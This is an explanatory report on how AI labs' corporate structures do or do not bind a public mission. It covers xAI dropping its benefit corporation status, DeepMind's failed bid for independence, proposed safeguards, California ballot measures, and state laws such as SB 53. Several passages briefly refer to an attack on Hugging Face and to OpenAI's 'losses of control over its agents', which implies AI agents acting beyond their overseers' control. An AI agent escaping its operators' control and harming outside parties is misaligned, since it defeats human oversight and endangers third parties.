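Most of the largest AI developers are ordinary businesses whose legal form includes no public mission. *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists the structures of eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations (PBCs), and only OpenAI is controlled by a nonprofit. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai are for-profit companies or parts of one. Elon Musk's xAI adopted a public purpose in 2023 and dropped it about thirteen months later.

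No lab in the table below adopted a nonprofit parent after October 2025, though a smaller or newer lab may have done so without attracting attention. "Unconfirmed" marks details that the filings and reports used for the table do not establish.

| Developer | Legal form | Stated mission | Who controls the board | Who outside management can enforce the mission | Date of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
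| xAI at first | Nevada benefit corporation | "A material positive impact on society and the environment" | Unconfirmed | Holders of 2 percent of a class of shares; individual directors | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| xAI now | Part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation | No binding public mission confirmed | Musk, under the charter for SpaceX's planned listing | Nobody under Nevada's benefit corporation law | February 2026 |
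| Google DeepMind | Part of Google | No separate binding mission confirmed | Google | Unconfirmed | 2014 |
| Safe Superintelligence | For-profit; exact form unconfirmed | To build safe superintelligence | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | June 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | PBC; state of incorporation unconfirmed | Wide access to AI that people can adapt to their own needs | Mira Murati, according to press reports | Probably shareholders with enough stock | February 2025 |

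The French developer Mistral is missing from the table because its legal form, mission and board control are unconfirmed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Mistral and xAI an F for governance and accountability. Neither company answered the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so the grades may partly reflect the lack of responses.

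The same index gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-minus. The grades cover more than legal form, but OpenAI, which has a nonprofit parent and a safety committee that can halt releases, scored only slightly better than DeepMind, a division of Google.

### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

xAI began on March 9, 2023 as a Nevada corporation, according to the Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023). The Future of Life Institute reports that in April it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was a "material positive impact" on society and the environment as a whole.

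Those words come almost directly from the definition of general public benefit in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), which requires every benefit corporation in the state to pursue such a benefit. A company can also name a specific benefit in its charter and give it priority over other interests. xAI could therefore have put safe AI ahead of profit, but the purpose it reportedly chose doesn't mention AI.

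On paper, Nevada's form is stricter than the Delaware one that OpenAI and Anthropic use. A Nevada benefit corporation must report to its shareholders every year and post the report on its website. It must measure its performance against an independent organization's standard, although nobody has to audit the result. If the company neglects its purpose, any director can sue, as can any shareholder who owned at least 2 percent of a single class of shares at the time.

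Benefit status is also harder to give up in Nevada than in Delaware. A Delaware PBC can usually do so with a majority of its shares, but a Nevada benefit corporation needs two-thirds of the votes in every class and series, including shares that normally carry no vote. Not voting has the same effect as voting against the change.

xAI left anyway, in May 2024. If it followed the statute, investors with just over a third of any one class could have stopped it, even if Musk owned most of the company. Either enough outside investors in each class agreed, or Musk and his allies already held two-thirds of every class. The result of the vote is unconfirmed.

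An investor who had backed xAI for its public purpose and was outvoted on ending its benefit corporation status would have had little recourse. When a Nevada company becomes a benefit corporation, shareholders who object can make it buy their shares at market value, but Chapter 78B gives no such right to those who object when it gives up that status. Shareholders could have sued over neglect of the public purpose while xAI still had one, but a properly approved exit would probably not count as neglect.

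Nobody outside xAI had a say in the change. The chapter does not require a company to warn the public before it gives up benefit corporation status, and it gives the attorney general no role. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, which in xAI's case meant society as a whole. The amended charter goes into the state's records, but people have to look for it there.

Hardly anyone seems to have checked xAI's status for more than a year after it stopped being a benefit corporation. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI still described itself as a Nevada benefit corporation in November 2024, when it went to court against OpenAI, and again in May 2025. The change became public on August 25, 2025, when CNBC and LASST, a legal advocacy group, published accounts of it.

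Meanwhile, others kept citing xAI as an example. Altman did so in his May 2025 letter to employees, and OpenAI's lawyers did so while they were fighting xAI in court. JD Supra's *From Algorithms to Altruism* used xAI to illustrate "a growing trend" of AI startups with such structures.

If xAI's financial year ended in December, its first annual report was due by April 29, 2024, shortly before it dropped its benefit corporation status. The institute's account describes the duty to report but mentions no report from xAI. A watchdog that asked for the report that summer might have discovered the change a year sooner.

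The case suggests that a high voting threshold alone may not protect a company's purpose. Nevada required a much larger majority than Delaware does, but only investors could vote, and they had no financial reason to keep the purpose. California's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, requires the company to give the state 21 days' notice before changing its mission.

### From xAI to SpaceX

xAI bought X, Musk's social network, on March 28, 2025. SpaceX, his rocket company, then bought xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that xAI's parent company owed billions of dollars, brought in little revenue, and got much of that revenue from Musk's other businesses.

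xAI had given up its benefit corporation status before the merger, and with it two protections. If xAI had kept the status, a merger that ended that status would have needed the same two-thirds vote in every class. SpaceX might have avoided the vote by keeping xAI as a benefit corporation subsidiary, but then anyone who owned 5 percent of SpaceX could have sued if xAI neglected its purpose.

SpaceX prepared for its own stock market listing with two classes of voting shares. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. Class B holders alone also elect a majority of the directors, so Musk will choose that majority as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. He will choose the remaining directors too if he holds most of the combined vote. Anthropic's founders also outvote public investors, but a separate trust elects four of the company's seven directors. SpaceX's filing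 describes no comparable outside body with power over who runs xAI.

Musk defended his choices at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. On April 29, 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether operating an AI company for profit was a safety risk. He answered that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had that risk too, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He said he objected to turning a nonprofit into a for-profit business, which he called "having your cake and eating it too".

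The law treats xAI differently from OpenAI because xAI never held charitable assets. But xAI had declared a public purpose and then dropped it, and people continued to regard it as a benefit corporation for another year.

### Google DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind, a London laboratory, sold itself to Google in 2014 on terms that kept its technology out of military and surveillance uses, according to the full edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Its managers later tried to negotiate a more independent structure, proposing several options that included a partial spinout and a legal form that nonprofit groups use.

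Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report that an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. DeepMind's managers could have refused to sell in 2014 without a stronger guarantee, but once Google owned the company, they needed its consent.

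The sale to Google did solve DeepMind's funding problem, which its competitors still face. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), an article about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, describes the lab's parent company as one that "prints cash". DeepMind did not have to keep finding new investors, so it never faced the deadlines that OpenAI's investors imposed.

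The restrictions on military work did not last. In 2018 Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed those bans in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying blog post, which cited a "complex geopolitical landscape". In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, DeepMind's main model, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

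More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reconsider, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). In May, some of DeepMind's London staff launched a union drive. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June over the Pentagon deal.

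It is unclear whether the 2014 terms were still in force by then, or who could have enforced them. A buyer's promise to a founder is useful only while the founder wants to enforce it, and Hassabis had publicly supported the change. Employees could protest or quit, but they had no legal power to keep the restriction.

On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a Google senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and autonomy over its research, though Google can change this arrangement whenever it likes.

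### Labs founded by people who left OpenAI

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab as a PBC in February 2025, according to *Thinking Machines Lab*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. By July the lab had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia, so the PBC form did not prevent a new lab from raising a large sum.

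Its website describes its purpose as giving everyone the means to adapt AI to their own goals, according to IoT Evolution World. The public benefit in its charter may be worded differently. If the wording is similar, directors could pursue that benefit by selling a popular product, because the stated purpose concerns access to AI and doesn't mention caution.

Murati also reportedly kept unusual power over the company. Fortune (2025) relayed reports that she could win any board vote and that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times as many votes as ordinary ones. Founders who owned 1 percent of the company would then have slightly more than half of the votes. Thinking Machines declined to comment.

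If the lab is a Delaware company and its charter sets no higher threshold, its founders could probably end its PBC status without any other shareholder's support. They could also use their votes to protect the mission from investors, so the mission depends on what the founders want.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. He had been on the nonprofit board that dismissed Altman and lost the dispute with its own company that followed. Fortune (2024) described the new lab as a commercial enterprise, and the lab's founders said their team, investors and business model were all aligned with their goal.

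Choosing sympathetic investors can give a lab time to work without pressure to sell products. But investors can change their minds, and a lab that needs more money may have to accept less patient ones, as OpenAI did.

### Why the labs chose these structures

Nearly all these decisions came before October 2025, so the recapitalization cannot have caused them, but OpenAI's earlier troubles might have. Murati and Sutskever were both senior figures at OpenAI during the 2023 board crisis, and each later founded a company without a known nonprofit parent. This connection is inferred from their careers, and neither is known to have given it as a reason.

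Musk came closest to giving OpenAI's history as a reason. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI if that was so important. "I did. I created OpenAI," Musk replied, adding, "Why would I create another one?", according to Piedmont Exedra. He said this under hostile questioning, three years after he founded xAI, in a case that depended on portraying OpenAI as a betrayal, so it doesn't show what he was thinking in 2023.

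**The need for capital** explains more of these choices. A nonprofit has no shares to give investors or employees. Fortune (2026) reported that most new labs cannot match the cash that Google, Meta and OpenAI pay top researchers, so they offer equity that could one day be worth billions. A nonprofit can offer equity through a for-profit subsidiary, as OpenAI did, but OpenAI's late-2024 funding came on condition that investors could own uncapped shares and, as Ebrahim noted, possibly sit on the board.

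Fundraising does not explain why a lab would choose to be a PBC instead of an ordinary company. According to Fortune (2025), Altman conceded in May 2025 that a "fully normal company" might raise money more easily. Yet Thinking Machines and Anthropic raised very large sums as PBCs, while xAI dropped its PBC status and still ended up heavily in debt. Investors seem to object much less to PBC status than to a cap on their returns.

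**Founders' wish for control** is consistent with the voting arrangements at SpaceX, Thinking Machines and Anthropic. Founders who want control have an obvious reason to avoid a nonprofit parent, since its board could dismiss them, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. But founders don't always get the control they want. Okike, an investor, told Fortune that few investors would accept terms like Murati's, because a founder who wins every vote leaves the other directors no say in decisions such as selling the company. DeepMind's leaders had already sold their company and could not get even partial independence.

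Founders in other industries have also rarely given outsiders the power to override investors to protect a company's mission. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School identified only three for-profit companies that had ever installed guardians with this power, according to Fortune (2026): the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's experience is therefore not needed to explain why other labs lack such guardians.

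Some companies may have become PBCs because their lawyers used standard documents. The best evidence is xAI's stated purpose, which repeats the statute and adds nothing about the company's work. Nevada law requires that general purpose, so the wording alone does not prove that xAI chose it carelessly. But a company can adopt such a purpose without changing its plans, which would help explain why xAI gave it up so quickly. Gizmodo's explanation was that xAI was following OpenAI and Anthropic. Both explanations could be true if lawyers recommended a form that competitors had made popular.

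A company founded since the recapitalization would give better evidence of OpenAI's influence. On the day Hassabis stepped down, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several colleagues announced they were leaving to start a company, with Google as an investor, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). The new company's legal form is unconfirmed. Unlike Musk in 2023 or Murati in early 2025, Dean and his colleagues can study how OpenAI's restructuring turned out before they write their charter.

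## What advocates propose to make a mission binding

People who fought or studied OpenAI's restructuring have proposed many safeguards that the founders of a new lab could adopt. Most would give someone with no financial stake advance notice of a change and the power to block it. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners tried to write some of these safeguards into California law and failed each time. The laws that did pass, in California, New York and Illinois, apply to large AI developers regardless of their corporate structure.

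### Directors who serve on both boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The obvious remedy is a nonprofit board that shares no members with the board of the company it controls. The nonprofit's directors could then reject a share sale without having just approved it as company directors.

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain proposed milder measures. Its statement, signed by a former OpenAI employee and by lawyers from two advocacy groups, including Encode, listed steps that would show OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. The nonprofit would appoint another separate director with relevant expertise and a chief executive independent of the company, which ruled out Altman. It would also give its Safety and Security Committee full-time staff and outside experts. By September 2026, OpenAI had clearly taken only the first of these steps,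 by appointing Christiano as a director.

Separate directors know less about the company because they depend on what its managers send them. OpenAI's agreement with the states partly solves this by letting the safety committee's chair attend the company's board meetings, and a founder could give every nonprofit director the same right. Money is a smaller problem, since fifty overseers costing $500,000 each would take 2.5 percent of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in a year.

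The nonprofit also needs its own lawyers, because a firm that advises both it and the company cannot easily tell one to sue the other. Even then, the company can recommend friendly directors to the nonprofit or lend it employees who expect to return to their old jobs. A stricter rule would list the ties that disqualify a director, such as running a business that is one of the company's customers, and let someone other than the company's board apply it.

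*AI Governance*, an essay from the investment firm Variant, recommends separating control from financial gain. A trust or foundation would hold the votes for the board but own little or no equity. Anthropic's trust fits this description, but the OpenAI Foundation does not, because it has a large stake and a warrant. A body without shares needs another source of income, and managers could pressure it if they set its budget every year. An endowment at the start would avoid this dependence.

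### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Not For Private Gain also asked OpenAI to publish the terms of the warrant, the September 2024 resolution defining the safety committee's powers, and its plans for keeping the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival. Publishing these would cost almost no capital, although a company could reasonably withhold details that would help an attacker. Since the easiest way around a disclosure rule is to put the important terms in a side agreement, the rule would have to cover every document that affects who controls the board, including agreements like the one behind Anthropic's trust.

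Publication doesn't help much if the mission is vague. Christopher Marquis, a management professor at Cambridge, argued in *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (2025) that public benefit corporations (PBCs) should have to write measurable goals with deadlines into their governing documents and tie staff bonuses to those goals. He also wanted public annual reports, independent audits, and a chief ethics officer who could halt a product.

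Measurable goals would make a broken promise much easier to prove. But a company that sets its own goals can choose easy ones, and a target for safety tests could be out of date within a year. The ethics officer, who might stop a product, would need protection from being fired by the chief executive. Marquis's essay also shows why public records matter, because it describes xAI as a PBC fourteen months after xAI had given up that status.

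Fan and Nguyen, two legal scholars, want corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee, which shareholders could not then abolish. OpenAI and Anthropic already have one, and OpenAI's did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, so a law that only required a committee to exist would change little at either company.

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA makes a related criticism in a paper whose abstract appeared on LexBlog. He argues that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers". Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI already had one and used the form to legitimize profit. The Hugging Face attack fits his complaint because it happened before any release that the safety committee could have halted.

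### Who could sue

Musk attached no written conditions to his donations, and a PBC's intended beneficiaries have no right to sue over its mission. A founder could address both problems with a contract in which the lab makes promises to an independent safety organization, such as keeping a staffed safety committee. The contract would let the organization inspect the lab's records and ask a judge to enforce the promises.

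Investors would worry that a contract letting an outside organization enforce the lab's mission would bring constant lawsuits. The contract could reassure them by covering only specific promises and excluding damages. It would fail if the lab picked a friendly organization to enforce it, paid most of that organization's budget, or could persuade the organization to cancel it. A legislature could instead let attorneys general enforce the stated benefit of a public benefit corporation (PBC), as they do a charity's purpose, but few of them have the staff to do so.

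A ballot measure proposed in California would have given members of the public a financial reason to sue. They could have sought penalties when officials were not already pursuing the violation, and kept 25 to 50 percent of the money, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-032* (2026). The largest listed civil penalty was $20 million, so a successful plaintiff could have kept $5 million to $10 million. That would have attracted people with good evidence as well as people hoping for a quick settlement, especially since a losing plaintiff would usually not have had to pay the company's legal costs.

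Investors could also act as enforcers once a company lists on the stock market. Lévesque's November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute ends with ways to enforce a company's mission, including shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. A listed company must not mislead investors about anything important to its business. If it exaggerates its safety precautions and its shares fall when the truth comes out, investors can sue for their losses even if they own less than 2 percent of the company.

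Securities law, however, protects investors from false statements, and a company can comply by admitting that profit may come first. Activists also need votes to replace directors, and Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder. Lévesque herself expects stock listings to weaken companies' incentives to put their missions ahead of profit.

### Settlements without a judge

California and OpenAI can end their agreement by mutual consent, without a judge's approval. The attorney general could have filed the same terms in court as a consent judgment, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. Later changes would have needed the judge's permission. A judge might also have asked for the independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition was still requesting in May 2026.

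Not For Private Gain warned the attorneys general against relying only on OpenAI's own account of its compliance. An independent monitor could give them a second account. The state or a court would choose the monitor and the company would pay. The monitor would question staff, read internal records and report on a fixed schedule. With such a monitor, California might have learned of OpenAI's losses of control over its agents without issuing subpoenas.

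Court supervision takes time, which would have been expensive for OpenAI as investors' deadlines approached. It can also expose trade secrets, and the state risks having a judge reject the deal. A company can weaken a monitor by negotiating a narrow assignment or handing over documents slowly, and a monitor who hopes for similar work elsewhere may avoid writing a harsh report.

### Owners who can vote the mission away

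Delaware lets a company require more than a simple majority to change its certificate of incorporation. Under section 242 of the state's corporation law, shareholders can remove such a requirement only by the same larger vote, so a simple majority cannot lower the threshold and then change the mission. But a high threshold is of little use when only investors vote, as xAI's exit from benefit corporation status showed.

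A veto share lets one holder block a change however the others vote. It could be simpler than the special share that Morley and colleagues designed for Anthropic's trust, which mainly elects directors. The holder could veto only changes to the mission, a sale of the company, and changes to the share itself. The share would pay no dividends, and the charter would prohibit its sale and name a successor in case the holder closed down.

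Such a share departs from the usual terms for startups. Weiss (2026) compares those terms with OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements on control, economic rights and choice of legal entity. Investors may pay less for a company they cannot freely sell. Still, SoftBank stayed invested in OpenAI when the nonprofit kept control, and Anthropic raised a very large sum with its trust in place. A veto that does not limit profits would probably deter much less investment than a profit cap.

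A more serious objection is that a binding mission makes a lab less flexible. If an outsider had held OpenAI to a stricter version of its 2015 promise about open source technology, the company might have had to publish models it had come to consider dangerous. It is safer to make the purpose binding and let the lab change its methods.

A company can also keep the mission's wording and move the business to another entity, for example by merging or by developing its next model in an affiliate, so the veto has to cover those steps too.

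### An attempted change of mission

A hypothetical lab began as a charity and moved its business into a Delaware PBC under a court-approved settlement. An independent trust holds a veto share. Changing the mission requires 75 percent of shareholder votes. Investors hold 45 percent of the votes, founders 35 percent and employees 20 percent. A large investor offers new funding if the lab removes the word "safely" from its mission.

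1. **The company's directors** must approve the new wording. Suppose they do, by five votes to two.
2. **The company** then publishes the proposal and sends it to the trust, the attorney general and the monitor. Nobody can act on it for 60 days, which gives the monitor time to report on what would change in practice.
3. **The trustees** must consent in writing, with advice from their own lawyers. If they refuse, the proposal fails.
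4. **The shareholders** vote. Investors and founders together have 80 percent, so they can pass the change without a single employee. The founders can also block it by themselves.
5. **The attorney general** must consent in writing.
6. **The judge** must find that the new wording still serves the charity's original purpose. Only then can the company file the amendment with Delaware, which puts it into effect.

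The table compares the consents this lab needs with those for OpenAI and an ordinary PBC.

| Who must consent | Invented lab | OpenAI | Ordinary Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's directors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nonprofit or trust | Yes, with no shared directors | Yes, with nine of 11 directors shared | No such body |
| Shareholders | 75 percent of votes | At least a majority | Usually a majority |
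| Attorney general | Yes | No, but California and Delaware get 21 days' notice | No |
| Judge | Yes | No | No |

The investor's deadline could still scare the trustees into agreeing, much as staff pressure defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The remaining protection would then be the attorney general and the judge, who would not lose money by refusing.

The managers' best tactic would be to keep the word "safely" but interpret it loosely. They would need nobody's consent, because the certificate would stay the same. The lab would need the monitor, or an outsider with the right to sue, to catch the loose interpretation.

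### AB 501 and the ballot measures

In March 2025, while the attorneys general were still reviewing OpenAI's plan, California legislator Diane Papan introduced AB 501. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) reported that the bill covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with at least $100 million in combined revenue over any five-year period. The bill would have barred them from selling assets worth more than $100 million in total or becoming a business corporation, including a public benefit corporation (PBC).

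A flat ban would have spared the attorney general from proving that a particular deal harmed the charity, but it would also have blocked sales that helped a charity. OpenAI could also have argued that it was exchanging one financial interest for another, not selling anything, and that the nonprofit itself was not converting.

The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a petition for AB 501, according to Marcus in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit*. But on April 3, about ten days after introducing the bill, Papan replaced its whole text with provisions about liens on aircraft, as Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI's For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported. AB 501 became law in September 2026 as a measure on lawsuits and liens, according to CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026).

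Campaigners then tried to go directly to voters. In December 2025 Poornima Ramarao filed a ballot measure sponsored by the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)* describes the first version, which would have created a "charitable encumbrance". Anything a large research charity owned or developed would have had to keep serving its original charitable purpose, even after the charity transferred it to a company. A new state board could also have reversed conversions made since January 1, 2024, including OpenAI's.

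The encumbrance was a clever way to stop companies from evading a mission by moving the business. But it would have been hard to apply to software, because engineers constantly reuse and rewrite code, and a court would have had to decide how much of a new AI model came from charitable property. Buyers would also have paid less for assets with this duty attached.

The amended measure applied to research and technology charities that changed their legal form or transferred significant assets, and to the companies that received those assets. Changing the terms of a conversion agreement would have required the consent of the new board, the state's Department of Justice and a court. A court would also have had to approve any decision by the nonprofit to give up control. The OpenAI Foundation's board can now make that decision by itself after notifying the states.

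The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Nonprofit Research Organizations and Associated For-Profit Entities* (2026) summarized two further requirements. A nonprofit that controlled a converted company would have had to appoint independent directors and put public benefit ahead of profit. Any regulated organization developing advanced AI would have needed the board's approval before materially expanding its technology's capabilities. The second requirement could have restricted OpenAI but not Google, which has no charitable assets.

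For serious violations, the measure included a penalty of at least the market value of everything the organization owned. The penalty might have deterred a company from breaking its agreement, but a judge would probably have hesitated to impose it. The Legislative Analyst's Office could not say whether the state and federal constitutions would allow every provision. It expected the measure to cost the state millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and possibly the low hundreds of millions, mostly covered by fees and penalties.

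Supporters needed 546,651 signatures, according to the California Secretary of State. Hackeling's *Initiative* (2026), an official notice to county registrars, recorded that they submitted too few and that the measure failed on August 14, 2026.

Alexander Oldham, an East Bay resident with no campaign experience, had proposed two other measures. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* quotes the official summary of one, which would have regulated AI companies incorporated as PBCs or nonprofits "under California law". Read literally, that wording would have excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which are incorporated in Delaware. The measure would have required the companies it covered to demonstrate their public benefit, help workers displaced by AI and get a commission's approval before substantially expanding their systems' capabilities.

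Hackeling notified the counties on February 26, 2026 that Oldham had withdrawn that measure, and a second notice that day reported the withdrawal of the other, on large AI companies. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oldham told Politico he gave up because of intimidation by OpenAI. That is one side's account of the dispute. Cost is also an obstacle, since collecting enough signatures in California typically takes millions of dollars. Voters never voted on any of these ideas.

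### Laws that apply whatever the structure

California's SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*. The law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and respect whistleblower protections.

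New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Marquis wanted audits for PBCs, but this law will cover large frontier developers whether or not they have declared a public mission.

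Unlike a charter, laws like these cover a company's competitors, which helps to answer Anthropic's objection to slowing down alone, and shareholders cannot vote to repeal them. They also give employees who report dangers rights that the company cannot withdraw, whereas a board can usually rewrite its own whistleblower policy. The *OpenAI Report Card* noted that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with independent audits and shutdown controls.

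However, the companies still write the frameworks and can weaken them. Illinois's auditors will add little if they only check whether a developer followed its own lenient rules. Watchdogs such as the Midas Project can accuse a company of violating SB 53, but only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties.

A charter can control decisions that these laws leave to the company. It can set out who appoints the directors, require them to ignore profit when safety is at stake, and let them refuse a takeover. It can commit the company to sharing the gains from AI or helping a safer rival. It can also bind a lab long before its revenue reaches $500 million. A developer could publish its framework, report every incident on time and pass its audit, and still release a model that an independent safety committee would have stopped.

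Some state officials also want a national law. *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that a bipartisan coalition of 26 attorneys general urged Congress in September 2026 to create a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately. Such a law could cover developers in states that have not passed their own, but it could also override the three state laws, depending on its wording.

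## Whether the episode raised or lowered confidence in corporate safeguards

Officials, campaigners and legal scholars have variously concluded that nonprofit control worked in OpenAI's restructuring, that it worked in part, that it failed, and that corporate structure is the wrong tool for managing public risk. They disagree mainly about what to compare the outcome with, whether a power counts if nobody uses it, and whether any structure changes what a company does. The record since October 2025 suggests that the attorneys general preserved real legal powers for the nonprofit, but there is little sign that those powers have changed OpenAI's conduct. Investors bought huge amounts of Anthropic's shares despite its mission safeguards, which could mean that they accept such safeguards or that they don't expect anyone to use them.

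### Four verdicts on one outcome

The officials involved thought the safeguard had worked. Jennings had asked for the mission to come first and for the nonprofit to keep control, and on paper she got both. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company. The Office of Senator Chris Coons said the deal would keep a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" in control and better protect Americans from AI's risks, although the nonprofit's actual mission is to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI emphasized the Foundation's financial stake, describing it as "positioned to be the single largest long-term beneficiary" of OpenAI's success. All of them had either negotiated the deal or stood to benefit if it looked good.

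Not For Private Gain thought the safeguard had partly worked. It concluded that OpenAI had mostly kept the ability to build AGI safely and for everyone's benefit, but had lost some of the guardrails that would stop bad directors from doing otherwise. The campaign still considered the result contrary to the charitable mission, because OpenAI had created its business in 2019 to serve that mission and was now treating commercial success as an end in itself.

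Robert Weissman thought the safeguards had failed. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, published the day the deal closed, he predicted that the Foundation would behave like an ordinary corporate foundation, doing some good work in the service of the business. He wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and transfer its shares and the value of its control to new charities. A journalist's account published the same day was titled *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

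Other critics doubt that any corporate structure could have done much better. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter the *Harvard Law Review* published in 2025 before the recapitalization, makes this case. The term "amoral drift" comes from Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for listed companies' tendency to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because the bidder plans to drop an expensive safety practice. A shareholder who dislikes the plan sells anyway, knowing that one small vote won't stop it. Directors who foresee this may drop the practice themselves to keep bidders away.

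Hart and Zingales suggested moving power away from shareholders, such as to a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar, but the chapter argues that they guarded against the wrong people. AI labs pay employees and some suppliers partly in equity because they can't afford to pay them entirely in cash. These "superstakeholders" want profit as much as shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by leaving. The chapter concludes that if citizens believe AI is seriously dangerous, they should not leave the problem to arrangements that companies make for themselves.

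### Compared with what?

The table, based on Not For Private Gain's comparison, shows how much the verdict depends on the starting point.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | In safety and security decisions only |
| What the nonprofit controls | The business itself | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | The appointment of directors; safety and security decisions |
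| Supervision of the business through charity law | Yes | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 2025 agreement |
| Nonprofit authority over AGI | Yes | No | No separate right |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 percent, plus everything above the profit caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, plus a warrant |

The outcome is better than the December 2024 plan in every row except the one on AGI. Compared with OpenAI's previous structure, the nonprofit is worse off in the first, second and fourth rows. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure about the last row because the terms of the caps and the warrant are secret.

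Officials and Not For Private Gain both credit the deal with improving on OpenAI's plan. That comparison is reasonable for judging the attorneys general, since the plan is the best evidence of what OpenAI would have done without them. But it also rewards an aggressive opening offer. If a company asks for complete freedom and settles for most of it, the settlement looks like a victory for the other side. There is no evidence that OpenAI used this tactic deliberately, but another lab could.

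The structure that OpenAI promised in 2019 is the fairer standard for judging the safeguard itself. By that standard, it held only in part, and only because two outsiders intervened.

The third row is the hardest to score. Not For Private Gain pointed out that the attorneys general can now supervise less of the business because the nonprofit controls less of it. But it hoped that regular meetings and reports would make their supervision more active. California needed subpoenas after the Hugging Face attack, which is discouraging.

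Public Citizen instead compared the Foundation with an independent charity holding the full value of OpenAI's nonprofit. Such a charity could have criticized the company or funded research that embarrassed it, but it could not have stopped a model's release, as the Foundation can. Whether the charity would have been better depends on whether one expects the Foundation to use that power.

### Whether an unused power counts

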